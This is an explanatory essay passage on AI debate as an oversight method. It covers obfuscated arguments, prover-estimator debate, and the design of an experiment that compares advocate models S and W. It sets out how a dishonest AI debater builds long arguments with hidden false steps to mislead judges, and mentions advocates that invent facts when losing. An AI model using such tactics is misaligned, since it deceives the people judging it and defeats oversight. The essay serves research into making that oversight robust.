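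The results apply only to the advocates and judges in the study. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, Claude and Gemini were usually the most evenly matched pair of advocates. If the researchers had tested only those two, they might have concluded that the choice of advocate hardly matters. Similarly, the group can't learn how a sixth judge would decide by collecting more verdicts from the same five. It should report each judge's results separately and repeat the main comparison with judges it didn't use to design the study.

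Questions whose answers researchers can check may be easier to settle than the ones that matter. Many important decisions rest on long arguments, which have more places to hide a mistake.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the argument's many steps fails. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

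Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number known to have prime factors that are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

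To build such an argument, a debater chooses a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

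Suppose such an argument has 50 necessary steps, exactly one of which is false. A rater who can't tell the steps apart should think each is 98% likely to be true. Each estimate is reasonable, yet the argument is worthless. The same flaw can mislead every rater, so recruiting more may not help. The audit may pass each claim, and restyling and swapping will preserve the flaw. If the question had a known answer, the group would at least see that the conclusion was false, but on an open question it might credit S with a good argument.

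Raters can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, each had about 30 claims or questions before even half of it was expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim. Barnes and Christiano's evidence is a set of worked examples, so we don't know how often such arguments succeed. They add that the tactic is less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to confuse the judge.

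Checking steps at random helps only if the rater can check most of them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks one, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem. By the same reasoning, a rater who checks 20 steps of a 100-step argument has a 20% chance of finding a single flaw, and needs to check 95 steps for a 95% chance. But the more steps the rater checks, the more likely they are to reject a true argument by mistake. If they wrongly reject 1% of true steps, a flawless argument passes 95 checks only about 38% of the time.

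### The prover-estimator reply

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that subclaim until they reach one a person can judge directly. At each stage, the prover scores by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error. Before the last stage, an error means the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its earlier ones.

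Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover has little to gain. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way if each claim has only a few subclaims. The estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover.

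An honest prover is guaranteed to do well only under further assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the final human judgments must be right. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability of

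ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ now stands for a fixed stability factor. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a stability factor of 4. A 5% chance of error in each study then produces at most a 20% chance that the majority is wrong. In an argument with ten necessary steps the factor is 10, so the same 5% doubts could add up to 50%.

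The protocol may therefore reject true arguments that depend on every step. Its guarantees also hold only on average, so they don't ensure a correct verdict in every debate. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier version's definition of stability.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the protocol, and the discussion below the post raises two limits. Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. She and Christiano wanted to distinguish complicated true arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agrees that the estimator has to know roughly what the prover knows. A much stronger prover may make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. This matters for S and W, since S may be winning precisely because it knows more.

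The first attempt to train models this way didn't get far enough to test the idea. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used small Llama models on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim and the estimator gave probabilities near 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. But they also used small models, shallow debates and unreliable feedback, and their experiment can't separate these causes. They don't regard the result as a refutation, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments directly.

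The group can still use the idea of stability by asking raters how many of S's points could be wrong before the conclusion no longer held, and by looking separately at arguments that need every point. This identifies the arguments that a hidden flaw would damage most, though it won't locate the flaw.

Irving thinks debate experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. Barnes would rather see well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and aim to be right almost every time. She points out that an experiment designed to find a small but significant improvement needs so many examples that each has to be cheap and shallow. An experiment could combine the two approaches by judging most disputes quickly and setting aside a few for experts to study for days.

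### A version for a small budget

A group with little money could use 120 known-answer disputes from an existing reading-comprehension collection and one AI judge. S and W write a case for each answer. The group then runs two comparisons, exchanging the sides each time and leaving the order to chance:

1. S's cases against W's, as written.
2. S's points against W's, with a third model writing up both lists in the same plain prose.

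This takes 480 verdicts. The third writer replaces both the neutral restyling and the swap. Someone should also check the claims in 20 of S's cases and 20 of W's against the stories, without knowing which advocate wrote each case.

If the correlation within disputes is 0.1, each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 59%. If S wins 65% of the time as written and 63% in the third writer's prose, S's points probably explain much of its lead. If S's win rate falls to 50% in the third writer's prose, the margin of error covers about 43% to 57%, so S's points could give it a modest advantage that the study missed.

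The small version can't show whether S found better points than W or chose better from the same ones. S's lead could shrink because it lost a misleading style, because it lost a clear one, or because the lists left something out. Checking 40 cases will expose an advocate that routinely invents facts, but not one that does so only when it is losing. The study also can't establish that an expert would find S's arguments sound, that a human judge would respond in the same way, or that S would keep its advantage on questions without an answer key.
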